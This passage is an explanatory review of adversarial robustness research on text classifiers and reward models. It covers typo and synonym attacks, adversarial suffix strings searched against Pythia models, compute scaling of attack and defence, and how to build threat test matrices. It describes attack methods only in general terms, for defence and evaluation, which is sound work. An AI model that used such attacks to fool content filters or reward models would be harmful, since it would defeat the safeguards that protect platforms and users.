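The last two columns seem to count only texts that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. The undefended AG News figure of 16.07%, for instance, matches 144 of the 896 articles that the classifier got right, and it can't be a share of all 1,000 test articles.

Training on typos helped in every case, but it gave only 12% to 56% of the gain from training on TextFooler. Training on TextFooler protected against PWWS about as well as against TextFooler itself, so robustness transferred between these two synonym attacks. The paper reports a shortfall from training on typos of up to 16.94 points, which is the gap for PWWS on offensive tweets, but the gap for TextFooler on the same tweets is 24 points.

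Dyrmishi and colleagues extended the training on DeepWordBug's typos from 5 passes to 20 and found no lasting improvement. They suggest that typos push texts into a few small regions of the classifier's internal representation, while synonyms spread them more widely. On positive film reviews, their measure of spread was 72% higher for TextFooler's synonyms than for DeepWordBug's typos. But the measure adds up distances over all successful examples, so an attack with more successes will score higher even if its examples are no more spread out.

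The terms "realistic" and "unrealistic" also need care. The study counts synonym attacks as realistic because they are supposed to satisfy Morris and colleagues' four kinds of constraint, though TextFooler often breaks them. As a check, the researchers ran the successful examples through a proofreading tool, which undid 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successes and 7.3% of TextFooler's. Typos are therefore a poor choice against a filter that corrects spelling, but people who post abuse do misspell words on purpose. The results are safer to read as a test of whether training on typo attacks protects against synonym attacks.

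The study didn't test the reverse, but results from Morris and colleagues' two LSTMs suggest that training on synonyms protects better against typos than training on typos does against synonyms.

The results for text fell between those for the study's two other domains. For detecting the network traffic of hijacked computers, training on examples that took little compute to generate but broke the rules of real traffic gave 100% accuracy against a realistic attack, the same as training on the realistic attack. Both attacks mainly altered the same feature, the number of bytes sent through one port. For detecting malware, the best low-compute method raised accuracy under attack only from 76.3% to 76.8%, while training on the realistic attack raised it to 95.2%. The two kinds of attack changed the files in quite different ways.

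Using examples that are faster to generate also saves the least time for text, because attacks on text are already fast. TextFooler took 0.7 seconds per example and DeepWordBug 0.15, while the realistic malware attack was over 20,000 times slower than its substitute. A developer worried about synonym attacks can therefore usually train on them directly.

### Model size and computation

The classifiers in these experiments were mostly small. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters for six classification tasks, including filtering spam and labelling film reviews. Their attacks search for a short string of words or word fragments that changes the classifier's label when added to the text, usually at the end. The original text stays intact, so the correct label rarely changes, but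 the strings are mostly gibberish that a reader would notice at once.

Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On IMDB reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference on a simple task that involved comparing the lengths of two words.

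Reward models also show no consistent relationship between size and robustness. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* tested three sizes of one published reward model and found that the middle one, with 3 billion parameters, resisted edits best. Sentence injection succeeded 0.46% of the time against the smallest model and 2.01% against the largest.

To compare attacks on models of such different sizes, Howe and colleagues measured the attack budget in computation instead of queries. For a model with N parameters, predicting on a text of D tokens (words or word fragments) takes about 2ND arithmetic operations, and training on the same text takes about 6ND. Each Pythia model's initial training, or pretraining, used 300 billion tokens and so took about 1.8 × 10¹²N operations. A budget of one millionth of that is 1,800,000N operations. One prediction for a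 200-token email takes 400N, so the budget allows about 4,500 predictions whatever the size of the model.

Success rose smoothly with this budget. If p is the success rate and C the computation, the results roughly follow

log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) = a log₁₀ C + b,

where a and b depend on the model, the task and the attack. With a = 1, doubling the computation would double the odds of success, taking a 2% success rate to 3.9% and a 50% rate to 67%. The curve has no plateau below 100%, so a robustness figure at one budget describes a single point on a slope.

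Adversarial training made the models much more robust. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 new adversarial examples to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts from the pool and the ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%. For spam, attacks using one millionth of the pretraining compute fooled the Pythia models about half the time before adversarial training, and less than 10% of the time after adversarial training that used 0.001% of the pretraining compute. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more compute overall, because each round used more.

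Howe and colleagues then measured how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate as the defender uses more for training. At every model size, when the defender doubled its computation, the attacker needed less than double to keep the same success rate. A slope of 0.5 on logarithmic axes, for example, would mean that the attacker needs only twice as much computation when the defender uses four times as much. Larger models shifted the curve in the defender's favour, and the researchers suggest that very large ones might eventually take more computation to attack than to defend, though this extrapolates beyond the models they tested.

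The comparison also leaves out how often each side uses computation. The defender trains the model once, while the attacker uses computation on every message and, at a 2% success rate, needs about 50 messages to get one through. Computation is the right limit to consider for an attacker who has a copy of the model, but an attacker without one will usually reach the platform's limit on submissions first.

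### Moving the same attack

Howe and colleagues also tested the hardened classifiers on attacks that they had not trained on.

| Training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strong search, string at the end | Weaker search, string at the end | Protection carried over at every model size |
| Random strings at the end | Strong search, string at the end | The success rate against small models fell from over 95% to under 75%, and larger models gained less |
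| Strong search, string at the end | Same search, string 90% of the way through | Large models kept most of their protection, while small ones gained less or stopped improving |
| Strong search, string at the end | Same search, string at the start | No model size was reliably protected |

The last two tests changed only the position of the string. A classifier trained on attacks that put gibberish only at the end of the text may have learned to discount the end, which would explain why protection faded as the string moved forward. Mixing the positions during training would test this. The test with the string at the start is slow, so the researchers ran it only once per model, and the result needs repeating. Protection also depends on the difficulty of the task. A model with 500 million parameters resisted the attack with the string at 90% when filtering spam, but not when deciding which of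 two chatbot conversations was less harmful.

### Building a matrix of training and test threats

The reranker table above is a small test matrix, with a row for each training threat and a column for each test threat. A tester who builds one for a classifier should include at least the following:

- An undefended row, and a column for accuracy on ordinary texts.
- At least one test threat that no row trained on, as with the language-model swaps.
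- Pairs of columns that differ in one respect, such as the position of an insertion or the strength of the search, so that a failure points to its cause.
- One budget and one rule for success within each column.

The rules can differ between columns, as they do for the reranker, but then numbers can only be compared within a column. A column that covers several variants of an attack can also hide a failure on one of them. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* spreads its simplest insertions evenly over the start, middle and end of the text and reports a single success rate, so a model that failed only on insertions at the start might still look fairly robust.

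Averaging over columns hides much more. The table gives two averages of the reranker's success rates, one over all five attacks and one that gives equal weight to the group of three edit attacks and the group of two insertion attacks.

| Trained against | Average edit attack | Average insertion attack | All five equally | Half edits, half insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.3 | 12.1 | 62.0 | 53.7 |
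| Rudimentary edits | 87.2 | 13.0 | 57.5 | 50.1 |
| HotFlip | 88.3 | 12.4 | 57.9 | 50.3 |
| Insertions | 97.4 | 0.1 | 58.5 | 48.7 |

Averaged over all five attacks, the three trained rerankers are within a point of each other, although insertions almost never succeed against one of them and the other two have no protection against insertions. Training against rudimentary edits has the best average in the fourth column, and training against insertions has the best in the fifth. The two columns differ only in their weighting, which in the fourth depends on how many attacks of each kind the test happened to include.

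An attacker chooses which attack to use, so a developer should check every column for a cell that is no better than the undefended row. The danger can be greater than even the worst column shows, because an attacker may try several attacks on the same text. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' test on Rotten Tomatoes, when the classifier had been trained on typos, 9.3% of the reviews survived TextFooler and 19.6% survived PWWS. Anywhere from none to 9.3% could have survived both, depending on how many reviews the two groups shared. To find out, the tester has to save the result for each text and count the texts that survive every attack.
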